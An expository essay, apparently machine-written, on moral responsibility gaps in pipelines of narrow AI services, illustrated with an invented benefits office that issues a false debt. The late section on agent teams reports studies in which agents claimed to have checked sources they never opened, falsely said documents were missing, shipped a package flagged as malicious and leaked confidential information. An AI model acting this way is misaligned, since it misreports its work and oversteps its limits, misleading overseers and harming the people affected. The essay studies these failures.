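# The problem of many hands in systems of narrow AI components

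## The problem of many hands and the systems it is applied to

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a bad outcome and no individual meets the conditions for responsibility, although the group seems responsible. Political theorists first described it in government, and writers have since applied it to company management, engineering, healthcare, finance and climate change. Everyone involved may have acted competently and in good faith, and anyone harmed may still find nobody who has to answer for it.

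Combinations of AI systems can produce the same situation. A bounded AI service is an AI system that does one kind of task, such as translating a contract or checking an address, within set limits of scope, time and resources, and then stops. Firms join these services into pipelines, in which the output of one service is the input of another. A component is any single service, model or tool in the larger system, and the aggregate result is what the whole pipeline does or decides. The components often come from different suppliers who know their own part well but know very little about the rest, so the aggregate result can be something that no supplier designed or examined.

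### Officials and programmers

The standard statement of the problem comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Philosophers at the time often discussed "dirty hands", the predicament of a leader who must do something wrong for the public good. Thompson found it strange that the leader in these discussions gathers the facts, makes the decision and carries it out alone. But in modern government, one official drafts a policy, another works out its cost, a minister signs it and several hundred people apply it, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for what the government did.

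People usually respond to the problem by assigning all the responsibility either to whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to the organisation collectively. Thompson held that both approaches distort the notion of responsibility. A minister who resigns over an error in a local office may have had no part in it and no means of knowing about it. Blaming the whole office treats an official who objected to the decision the same as one who pushed it through.

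Thompson preferred to keep asking which individuals are responsible, using two criteria. The causal criterion is whether an official's act or omission contributed to the outcome. The volitional criterion is whether the official acted without ignorance or compulsion. "It would have happened without me" is a causal excuse, while "nobody told me" and "I had orders" are volitional ones. Thompson proposed working out when such excuses remove responsibility, when they only reduce it and when they fail, and basing democratic accountability on the result. He returned to the subject much later, for organisations in general, in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017). He was still fairly hopeful about holding individuals responsible, arguing that a careful interpretation of the criteria finds more people responsible than a bare statement of the problem would suggest.

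That seems right for many scandals. But the method works by testing excuses, so it doesn't help when every excuse is valid. How often that happens depends partly on how an organisation divides its work, and software divides work very finely.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard and of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited all four barriers for machine learning.

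Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it through some faulty action. Nissenbaum considered people accountable when they step forward to answer for such harms. She worried that in a computerised society nobody would step forward, whether from evasion or honest puzzlement. When many hands are involved, the most visible and immediate cause of a mishap is often separate from the decisions that led to it.

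She found the problem at four levels, which Cooper and colleagues set out as follows:

1. Companies and other institutions produce software, and inside them there is often no one person responsible for all the development decisions.
2. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and these in turn rely on code from outside, which nowadays may be licensed or free.
3. A finished system depends on other finished systems, which may be unreliable or may fit badly with it.
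4. Hardware contributes too, and after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them was at fault.

All four levels can operate at once. The characteristic problem of a pipeline of AI services is at the third level, because one finished system depends on another at every connection, but the first two levels also recur inside each service.

Machine learning adds more contributors to a system. Some people frame the task or collect the data, while others choose a type of model, train it many times, pick the version that scores best on some measure, and monitor it after release. A bias introduced by the choice of data can grow during model selection. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that a large company has already trained, so one of their components is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues call this a recursive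 turn in the problem of many hands. It results in an awkward division of labour. The maker of a component ought to state the limits of its proper use, and the firm that builds it into something else ought to check that its own use is proper. If the maker leaves the intended use vague, it may share the blame.

The barrier of "bugs" also changes, because a statistical model is expected to be wrong sometimes. Suppose developers promise that their system for spotting skin cancer will be 94 per cent accurate, and it is. They can truthfully say of any cancer it misses that errors of this sort were foreseen. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but has no intentions.

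Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that people can overcome. They may well be right, but knowing which component contributed to a harm does not establish that anybody was at fault.

### When the gap is real

The phrase "many hands" covers two different situations. In the first, someone is to blame but is hard to identify because so many people were involved. In the second, even a perfect investigation would find no individual to blame. Nissenbaum's discussion of obscured causes mainly suggests the first. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors have been more interested in the second.

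Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, used climate change as an example and proposed defining the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their later book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, holds that the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any of its individual members morally responsible. Writers on the subject also call an outcome a responsibility void when someone ought to be responsible for it but no individual is.

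The first half of this definition requires the collective to be responsible; otherwise the outcome is simply a misfortune, not a problem of many hands. The book allows three kinds of collective: organised groups, people engaged in a joint action, and occasional collections, the book's term for people with no common aim who could still reasonably be expected to get together to prevent a harm or do some good. The book's long case study of the third kind concerns a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, in which farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community all played some role.

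A single company fits the first description, and some philosophers would go further and call it a group agent, which can form judgments and act on them as one. The suppliers of a pipeline look more like the Dutch farmers. They may never have met, and each wants to sell its own product. Whether one could reasonably expect them to organise depends on what they knew about each other and about how their products would be used, and people will honestly disagree about that. The book is of limited help here. It explains a collective aim as an aim in individual minds whose content may be "irreducibly collective", and the reviewer complained, with some justification, that this can mean something trivial or something much stronger.

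The gap widens with time. Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, raise the difficulty of allocating responsibilities among innovators, since innovation involves many agents and has unpredictable effects. An engineer may have finished her part and left the firm years before anyone combines it with something that makes it dangerous.

### The conditions for blame

What would each individual have to satisfy in order to be to blame? Lists vary a little, but they usually contain five conditions:

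- Causal contribution: her act or omission helped to bring the outcome about.
- Knowledge: she knew that it might, or she ought to have known.
- Control: she acted on her own reasons and not under compulsion, and the outcome was sensitive to what she did.
- Wrongdoing: she broke a duty or fell short of a standard of care.
- Capacity: she is able to understand moral reasons and to act on them.

A person must meet all five conditions to be fully to blame. A group can therefore have no blameworthy members, because different people can fail different conditions. For example, one person may have known of the danger but been unable to prevent it, while a colleague who could have prevented it did not know. In the view of Nissenbaum and most other writers, software does not meet the capacity condition, so the search for someone to blame always leads back to people.

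Control is the condition that gives philosophers the most trouble. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 argument that blame does not require the ability to have done otherwise. It requires only guidance control, meaning that the action came from a process that was the agent's own and was responsive to reasons. For an outcome that could have come about in several ways, Fischer and Ravizza also required that a different action by the agent would have led to a different outcome, given what everyone else actually did.

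Van de Poel and Sand test this on a case by the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, A, B and C, unaware of each other, each pour a portion of a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. If any one of them had held back, the other two portions would still have poisoned the lake, so on the strict requirement none of them had control and none of them is to blame. That seems wrong, and most people would say that all three are equally responsible. Van de Poel and Sand therefore suggest a weaker requirement, that there must be at least one possible scenario in which the agent's act makes the difference. If A and B pour and C does not, A's portion is decisive, and there are similar scenarios for B and C.

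Van de Poel and Sand admit that this version is quite weak and may include too much. This is a serious problem for I/O-style software pipelines, because with enough imagination one can describe a scenario in which almost any component tips the result, and then nearly every supplier had control. The strict version errs the other way, because under it no one whose contribution had a backup is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think the right condition lies somewhere between the two but do not claim to have found it.

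### Other kinds of responsibility

Responsibility can mean blame, but it has at least four other senses worth distinguishing from blame, because the same person can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind of responsibility. Anything that helped produce an outcome is causally responsible for it, even a frozen road or a line of code, and no moral conclusion follows from that alone.

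A duty of office is the forward-looking responsibility a person has, because of her position, to see to it that something happens or does not happen. Van de Poel and Sand adopt the political theorist Robert Goodin's analysis of "seeing to it". The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process is at work that will bring about the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. She need not do the work herself, which is why a manager can have such a duty. She has also done nothing wrong if she fulfills the duty but the result fails to come about through bad luck.

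Answerability is the duty to explain an outcome and to accept sanctions or pay for repair, whether or not one is to blame. Establishing the duty to explain takes less evidence than establishing blame. Van de Poel and Sand, who call this duty accountability, give the example of suddenly slapping someone in the face during a conversation. She may rightly demand to know why you did it, even if it turns out that you have a condition that causes seizures. She needs only a reasonable suspicion that you had control over your arm to ask for an explanation, whereas blaming you requires that you actually had it.

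The most influential treatment of accountability in institutions is by the political scientist Mark Bovens, and Cooper and colleagues combine it with Nissenbaum's work. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor, such as a ministry, and a forum, such as a parliamentary committee, another public body or, in some settings, a journalist. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face sanctions. Cooper and colleagues read this account as leaving a society to decide who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have directly caused the harm. Societies sometimes designate a party because it has the money to pay, is in a position to explain, or sits at the top of the organisation.

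The repair part of answerability is more disputed. Van de Poel and Sand report that H. L. A. Hart tied the moral obligation to compensate to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes be enough. They lean towards Honoré, at least for cases like the slap. If it hurt her badly, the person who slapped her should help her and call a doctor, whether or not a seizure caused the slap.

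Finally, legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose under the rules of a particular jurisdiction. It overlaps with moral answerability, but a legislature can make a party liable even if its moral answerability is disputed, and can exempt a party that is morally answerable.

Van de Poel and his colleagues distinguish similar senses of responsibility, though they define them slightly differently, and their book gives five versions of the problem of many hands, one for each sense. These distinctions are useful because an outcome may leave a gap in blame but none in answerability. The claim that nobody is responsible for a computer's decision is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which sense of responsibility is meant.

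### Comprehensive AI services

Much of the technical basis for the AI version of the problem comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Most earlier writing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had imagined it as a single rational agent with its own goals. Drexler thought that this abstraction came from idealised models of human decision makers and fitted actual AI development badly, because developers build systems that perform tasks. He proposed studying how people produce these systems, what the systems do and what they make possible, without assuming that there must be a central mind.

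In Drexler's model, which he called comprehensive AI services, general intelligence is a property of a large and growing stock of services that together can do any task people want done. AI research also consists of tasks, so existing services can help develop new ones faster, and improvement can compound without any one system rewriting its own code. Agents may exist, but as one class of product among others. Drexler meant the model partly to describe how the field was already developing and partly to recommend how it should continue.

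"Narrow" here refers to the task. A translation service might draw on enormous knowledge of the world and translate better than any human, but only translate. Drexler considered such a service safe and potentially superintelligent. He also argued that broad abilities are best built by composing well-focused ones, that even high-level design work breaks down into subtasks that do not look like an agent's work, and that restricting the information and resources that cross a service's boundary can limit what it does.

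Something has to connect the services. In Drexler's model, one service can have the task of developing other services, and there is no obvious reason why coordination could not be a service's task too, since deciding which service runs next, and on what input, is also a bounded task. His later open-agency model describes coordination more concretely. The software that does it is an orchestrator, which may be a fixed program of a few hundred lines or an AI agent. An orchestrator need not understand the services' joint purpose. That would take an integrating agent, human or artificial, who considers the whole task and makes trade-offs between its parts, and a pipeline can run without one.

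Drexler's reason for liking the model also makes responsibility hard to assign. He argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximising a utility function (a ranking of all outcomes by how good they are), and that even a system made up entirely of rational agents need not maximise one. If he is right, there may be no place in such a system where the overall result was weighed and chosen. The tight limits on each service stop it from doing much beyond its task, but they also give its supplier a good excuse for not knowing what happened beyond that task.

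Drexler discussed several risks of his model, including bad actors with powerful services, disruptive and addictive applications, and the use of services to develop dangerous agents. He also called for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the system as a whole. This last concern is almost the reverse of the problem of many hands, in which the whole system affects people's lives but no person or machine has been thinking about it as a whole.

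People arguably remain in charge, since Drexler has them set concrete goals and treats their oversight as a source of value. This means there is someone to question, but the customer who sets a goal may know very little about how others have divided it up, and a person overseeing one service sees only that service.

### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a public benefits office uses four AI services to recover overpaid benefits. The first reads documents, such as payslips and claim forms, and enters their contents in a database. The second matches each claimant with wage records. The third estimates an overpayment from the matched wages and the benefits paid. The fourth drafts and sends a letter demanding that sum. The arrangement resembles the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread people's yearly earnings evenly over fortnights to calculate welfare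 debts.

Seven parties are involved. A base-model supplier trained a general language model without benefits offices in mind. One vendor built both the document reader and the letter writer on that model, a second sells the wage matching, and a third sells the estimator. An integrator, the firm that joins components into one system, connected the four services and wrote the orchestrator, here a fixed program that runs them in order. The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use on its own authority, and it sends the demands under its own name. The seventh party is a clerk, who receives a list of names and amounts every morning and releases the letters. She can hold a letter back, but her screen does not show the wage records or the calculation.

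When a letter demands money that a claimant does not owe, the clerk is the most visible cause, but others made the decisions that shaped the letter. The third vendor chose the estimation method, the integrator made assumptions about the wage data, and the office chose what to show on the clerk's screen. The combined result is a demand for a particular sum from a particular person, and none of the four services has the task of getting that demand right. The text-reading service's task is to get the text right, and the estimator's is to apply its method to whatever figures it receives.

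Each vendor has a contract for its own product, and the integrator has a contract to make the products work together, which it takes to mean that data passes from one to the next without errors. No contract names an owner, meaning a person or organisation that must answer for the aggregate result. The office's complaints department forwards questions about the calculation to the integrator, which forwards them to the third vendor, whose staff can confirm that the estimator worked as described.

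## How services that each meet their specification produce a harmful result together

The estimator worked as described, as the third vendor's staff had confirmed, and so did the other three services. One claimant's case shows how together they still produced a false demand.

She earned $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights, $26,000 in all, and then the warehouse closed. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earned nothing and received a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under the office's rules, a claimant loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight, so she was entitled to every payment.

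### A false debt, step by step

1. The document reader copies her claim form and her 13 payslips, with their dates, into the database without a mistake.
2. The matcher finds the right person in the wage records and returns her income for the year, $26,000, which is correct.
3. The estimator divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. Someone with those earnings would lose $400 of each $600 payment, so the estimator multiplies $400 by 13 fortnights and returns an overpayment of $5,200.
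4. The letter writer receives a name, an address and an amount. It produces a clear letter telling her that she owes $5,200 and has 28 days to pay.

The clerk finds the name and amount on her morning list and releases the letter, so a woman who owes nothing gets a bill for $5,200.

Each vendor had a specification to meet and a test to pass before the office accepted its product:

| Service | Specification | Test |
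|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Enter the contents of each document in the database | Compare its entries with entries typed by people |
| Matcher | Return the right person's total income for the year | Compare its results with matches made by hand |
| Estimator | Divide yearly income by 26, apply the benefit rules, add up the difference | Recalculate a sample of cases on a spreadsheet |
| Letter writer | Give the sum, the reason and the deadline in plain language | Ask readers to find the sum and the deadline |

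All four services meet their specifications, but none of those specifications includes a necessary condition: dividing a yearly income by 26 gives an accurate fortnightly figure only if the person earned about the same every fortnight. The estimator's specification comes closest, since it prescribes the division, but it doesn't cover when the division would be wrong. The vendor's test can't reveal the omission, because it checks the program against a spreadsheet that also divides by 26. The matcher's vendor had no reason to mention the condition, since a yearly total is correct however unevenly the money came in. The letter writer received the number with nothing to mark it as an estimate.

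The integrator also tested the whole system by running a few hundred old cases through it and checking that each letter showed the sum the estimator had produced. The system passed. The dates of the woman's payslips were in the database all along, and comparing them with the dates of her benefit payments would have cleared her, but no service was assigned to compare them.

Her case is not unusual. People mostly claim this sort of benefit because they have lost work, so uneven earnings are common among the people whose records go into the estimator.

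It is hard to call any one component the broken part when a change to any of several would have prevented the harm. The matcher could have returned wages by the fortnight, the letter could have asked for payslips before demanding money, or the clerk's screen could have shown the calculation. The estimator may be defective, and perhaps its vendor should have known better, but it would be accurate for people with steady part-time jobs, and it would do little harm in an office that used its figures to decide whom to phone.

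### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between components that all work as their designers intended. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors probably gave a brief signal that resembled touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Such a signal was normal for the sensors, and the software met its requirements, which did not mention the signal.

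Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. An engineer can measure reliability one component at a time, by how often it meets its specification. Safety depends on whether the system as a whole stays within limits, and a perfectly reliable component can help push it outside them. For the benefits office, the limit might be "never demand money without evidence that the person owes it", which no vendor had agreed to follow.

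*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the place of human judgment in autonomous AI systems, makes a similar point about AI components and adds that using predictions can change later data. This could easily happen in the office. Some people who receive a demand for money they don't owe will pay it because they are frightened or have thrown away their payslips. The office records those debts as recovered, so a vendor who later checks the estimator against recovered debts will find it highly accurate. The paper concludes that checks at the boundaries between components must report such consequences to someone who can act on them. In the office, the complaints department notices them but can only forward the complaints.

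### How errors compound

The example so far has assumed that every component does its job perfectly, but real components make errors. Suppose that a pipeline has ten steps and each handles 98 per cent of cases correctly. If the errors are independent and any single error spoils the result, the pipeline gets 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 per cent, of cases right. For the office's four services the figure would be about 92 per cent, even though each vendor could truthfully advertise 98 per cent.

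Real errors are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the overall error rate. Suppose each of ten steps fails on 2 per cent of cases. If they all fail on the same cases, such as badly scanned ones, 98 per cent of results are still right. If no two steps fail on the same case, only 80 per cent are right. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives about 82 per cent, so it is already close to the worst possible result for these error rates.

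These rates don't stay fixed. A vendor measures its 98 per cent on its own test data, but in the pipeline its service receives whatever the previous service sends. If the matcher picks the wrong person, the estimator can do its arithmetic correctly and still produce a worthless answer. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) examined this kind of dependence in teams of language models. It planted an error in the first model's instructions and counted how many of the other models adopted it. In teams that worked as a chain, the error advanced one step at a time.

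In theory, checking helps a great deal. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates that when n agents make independent errors and pass them on unchecked, the whole system fails at most n times as often as one agent does. In the ten-step example, it fails about nine times as often. If a central checker catches nine errors in ten, each step lets through an error in 0.2 per cent of cases instead of 2 per cent, and about 98 per cent of final results are correct.

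That calculation assumes that the checker catches errors at the same rate wherever they come from. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same errors. The office's document reader and letter writer run on the same base model, so if an integrator also used that model as a checker, it might well miss the same errors they do.

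Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) also measured real systems. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, they compared single AI agents with teams of agents. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools. They tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. Agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These factors refer to errors in the running record of the agents' work, not to how often tasks failed.

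The effect of a team also depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centrally coordinated team did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning, where each step constrains the next, teams of every design did between 39 and 70 per cent worse. Kim and colleagues attribute some of this decline to the detail agents lose when they compress what they know into messages. The matcher also loses detail when it reduces 26 fortnights, half of them empty, to one yearly total.

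However, better checking of each step's output against its specification would not have helped the warehouse worker, because none of the four services that produced her letter made an error.

### How errors entangle

Multiplying reliabilities also assumes that each output is either right or wrong, and that a right output is at least as good for the next service as a wrong one. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found that neither assumption held for a photo-captioning system that Microsoft researchers had built.

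The system has three components. A visual detector lists words for what it detects in the photograph, each with a score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker compares these captions with the photograph and picks the best. To find out which component most needed work, Nushi and colleagues hired people online to do parts of each component's job. These workers corrected the detector's list of words, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed the corrections back into the running system, and other workers judged the resulting captions. This simulates a better component without the expense of building one.

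They did this for 1,000 photographs, with the following results:

| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model, all corrections | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered most, although the designers had expected the detector to. More surprisingly, correcting the activities (the verbs in the detector's list) made the captions slightly worse, and making all the detector corrections together gave a lower figure than correcting the objects alone.

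These drops are small and are weak evidence on their own. The fall from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent, for example, amounts to seven photographs in a thousand. The individual photographs are more convincing because they show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, a teddy bear is wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model, which gives a teddy bear in glasses a low probability, produced a worse caption, about a person. Correct verbs also led to bad captions, such as "A woman holding an office", when the language model couldn't fit them into a sensible sentence.

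Errors can also have several partial causes. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had put the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the score. Each component performed slightly badly, and Nushi and colleagues conclude that the components' individual effects on the error cannot be separated. One component's limits also restrict what the others can achieve. Even a perfect reranker could choose a good caption for only 80.8 per cent of the photographs, because the rest had none in the top ten.

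The study's warning applies to any pipeline in which one component has adapted to the faults of another, although the study examined only one captioning system, now a decade old, and a single model can now describe a photograph. Suppose that the office's matcher used to list a job twice whenever an employer changed its name, and that the estimator's vendor made the estimator discard one of any two similar jobs. The matcher's vendor then fixes the duplicates. The estimator now discards real second jobs, so the office misses real overpayments. Both vendors have improved their products by their own tests, and neither would discover the problem without running the two together on cases to which someone already knows the answer.

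### Fair components in an unfair system

In general, a public office can't certify fairness one component at a time, much as it would want to. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with regard to a task have similar chances of each outcome. More exactly, the difference between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them on a scale made for that task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, the distance is zero and their chances of seeing an advertisement for it must be the same.

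Now suppose an advertiser of household goods competes with the employer for one space on a web page. Anna and Beth are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each of them half the time, which is fair. The household advertiser bids for Anna 60 per cent of the time and for Beth 10 per cent, which is also fair by its own standard, since Anna buys far more household goods. If both bid, the household advertiser wins. Anna therefore sees the job advertisement 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and Beth sees it 45 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.5). The employer has treated them identically, yet Beth is more than twice as likely to see the job advertisement.

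These numbers are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento prove the general result. For any two tasks on which people differ in relevant ways, there are classifiers that are each fair alone but unfair when they compete, whatever rule settles the ties. The theorem does not show that most combinations are unfair, but Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common and point to observational studies of advertising that found uneven delivery.

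As a remedy, they also propose that the web page first pick one advertiser at random and only then ask whether that advertiser wants to bid. With even odds, Anna and Beth each see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time. The advertisers need not cooperate or change anything, but someone has to run the lottery, and the page will show fewer advertisements overall. A fair result here requires a decision about the whole page, which neither advertiser can make.

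Group averages can mislead in a different way. Suppose that the office buys a service that stops a letter when a claimant's papers appear to be in order. Among claimants who owe nothing, it clears each part-time worker with a probability of 75 per cent. It clears half of the seasonal workers every time and the other half only 50 per cent of the time, so their average is 75 per cent too. The office then buys a second service with the same probabilities and independent errors, and must decide how to combine them:

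| Rule for stopping a letter | Part-time workers cleared | Seasonal workers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 75% | 75% |
| Either of two services clears the claimant | 93.75% | 87.5% |
| Both services must clear the claimant | 56.25% | 62.5% |

Each service treats the two groups equally on average, but the "either" rule favours part-time workers and the "both" rule favours seasonal workers. Dwork and Ilvento, who supply the percentages for one service and for the "either" rule, regard this divergence as something of a technicality, because the "either" rule brings individuals closer together even as the group averages separate. Under that rule, the chances of the worse-off half of seasonal workers rise from 50 to 75 per cent. This defence fails for the "both" rule, which lowers their chances to 25 per cent while the other half stay at 100. Nobody could learn from testing the services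 separately which group would come off worse.

Adjusting one component to fix an unfair overall result can also hide the problem. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, an employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement, so it raises its bids for all women. The overall numbers even out, but mothers still don't see the advertisement because a household advertiser outbids the employer for them. The employer can't easily detect this, since it may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing individual components is not enough to determine whether a system is fair, since components that look unfair can sometimes form a fair system.

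The order in which components run can affect the outcome. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues gave 5,760 artificial credit applications to a chain of four language-model agents with fixed roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, and tried all 24 possible orders. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent and was lowest when the risk manager went first. Larger models were less sensitive to order, but the paper gives their range as 14 percentage points in one passage and more than 21 in another, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. The models were also fairly old when the paper appeared. An integrator might easily choose the order of services for technical convenience and, in doing so, affect who gets a loan.

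### Trade-offs that belong to no component

The office's matcher must make some wrong matches or miss some right ones, and its vendor chose a setting between the two extremes. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong match does. The harm is slight if a caseworker opens a file, and serious if a stranger gets a bill for $5,200. The vendor sells the matcher to many customers and doesn't know which will happen.

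Other vendors made similar choices. The letter writer's vendor measures success by how many readers can find the sum and the deadline, and a paragraph explaining that the sum is only an estimate would lower that score. The estimator's vendor promised results within a second, so the estimator can't wait for payslips. Each choice is sensible for its own product, but together they determine how many innocent people the office will pursue for every thousand dollars it recovers. Nobody chose or even calculated that number, and the orchestrator, a fixed program, cannot take it into account.

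*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty among AI agents. Agents that plan together may weigh performance against safety differently, and choices that are best for each agent can be worse for the group. A shared message doesn't necessarily help, because one automated vehicle may interpret "slow down due to road conditions" differently from another. This is a position paper based on a review of other people's work, so it is better evidence that these conflicts are possible than of how often they occur.

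*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) defines the resulting harm as a "negative emergent norm", a persistent pattern in which a system breaks a stated rule with more than some small probability, although no individual agent's policy encodes the violation. The false debts mostly fit this definition, but it requires the designers to have declared a rule for the whole system, such as a ceiling on inequality or a ban on collusion, against which a monitor can compare the system's behaviour. The office never declared one, so such a monitor would have had no rule to check against.

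Contracts might solve this quite well, but someone would still have to consider the whole system. The integrator might, for example, charge every vendor a penalty for each false demand, so that each would adjust its own product. Someone would first have to make the missing trade-off by deciding how large the penalty should be compared with the value of a recovered debt.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

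Researchers have studied failures of this kind most closely in teams of general-purpose AI agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of a team's messages and actions) from seven frameworks for running such teams. The tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general assistance, and the systems' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent.

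Six experts first read about 150 traces closely and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled a smaller sample separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. A language model labelled the full collection, after the researchers had checked it against the human labels. Adding up the published shares for each kind of failure gives roughly the following division:

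| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, failing to notice that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting on a wrong assumption without asking, withholding information, doing something other than what one's own reasoning supports |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

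One team's chess program passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. The tests for the document reader and the estimator are similar, since they check whether a product runs correctly but not whether it does the right thing. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall aim to one framework, its success rate rose by 15.6 per cent with the same underlying model. They take this as evidence that much of the problem comes from how people organise the agents, and they doubt that better models alone will solve it.

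The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing such teams, compared several language models as judges of why runs had failed and found that they sometimes disagreed even when given identical definitions. It also found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so an operator who watches only for crashes will miss them. For example, the warehouse worker's case would appear in the office's logs as four successful operations.

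The newest evidence comes from much stronger models in a setting closer to a pipeline with several suppliers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held documents that the others couldn't see. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 488 scenarios ranged from legal work to contract negotiation. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted text that another had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Another reported that documents had not been provided, when agents it had never contacted were holding them.

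Checks did happen when the researchers had built them into the procedure, for instance as an automatic comparison of two results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that without such checks a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant. They also found that knowledge of a problem and the authority to act on it can lie with different agents. In one software release, the agent responsible for security flagged a package as malicious, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The office's clerk, by contrast, has the authority to stop a letter but lacks the knowledge that would lead her to use it.

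A good overall score could hide all this. In one scenario, two agents settled a dispute over a service contract for $24,000, and the settlement passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had reached it by disclosing confidential information about the cause of the failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling, and they claim only that these failures occur, not how often.

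Agents seem particularly likely to misjudge uncertainty in what other agents pass to them, giving it too little weight or too much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case study in which the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence. This resembles the office's letter, in which an estimate became a debt. Bajaj and colleagues observed the opposite among their credit agents. When an early agent described an applicant as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the later risk manager tended to read the phrase as a warning, and denials rose by 23 per cent compared with neutral wording of the same facts.

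Much of this does not carry over to narrow services. General-purpose agents hold conversations and choose their own next steps, so they can repeat a step, wander off the task or stop too soon. A fixed program that runs four services once each cannot fail in these ways. Together with lost conversations and failures to notice that a task is finished, these make up about 44 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Those were failures on benchmark tasks, which are not the same as harm to people. Narrow services are also easier to test, because their inputs and outputs have a set form.

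On a similarly rough sorting, about a quarter of the failures involve unasked questions, withheld information or poor checking, which carry over most directly to narrow services. Narrow services are worse off than agents in one respect, because they can ask only the questions that someone thought of when designing their interfaces. An agent that received a yearly income could ask whether the person had worked all year, though current agents seldom do. The estimator can't ask the matcher this, and the matcher couldn't answer if it did. The condition about steady earnings should have come up when the interface was designed.

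## Whether anyone who contributed can be blamed

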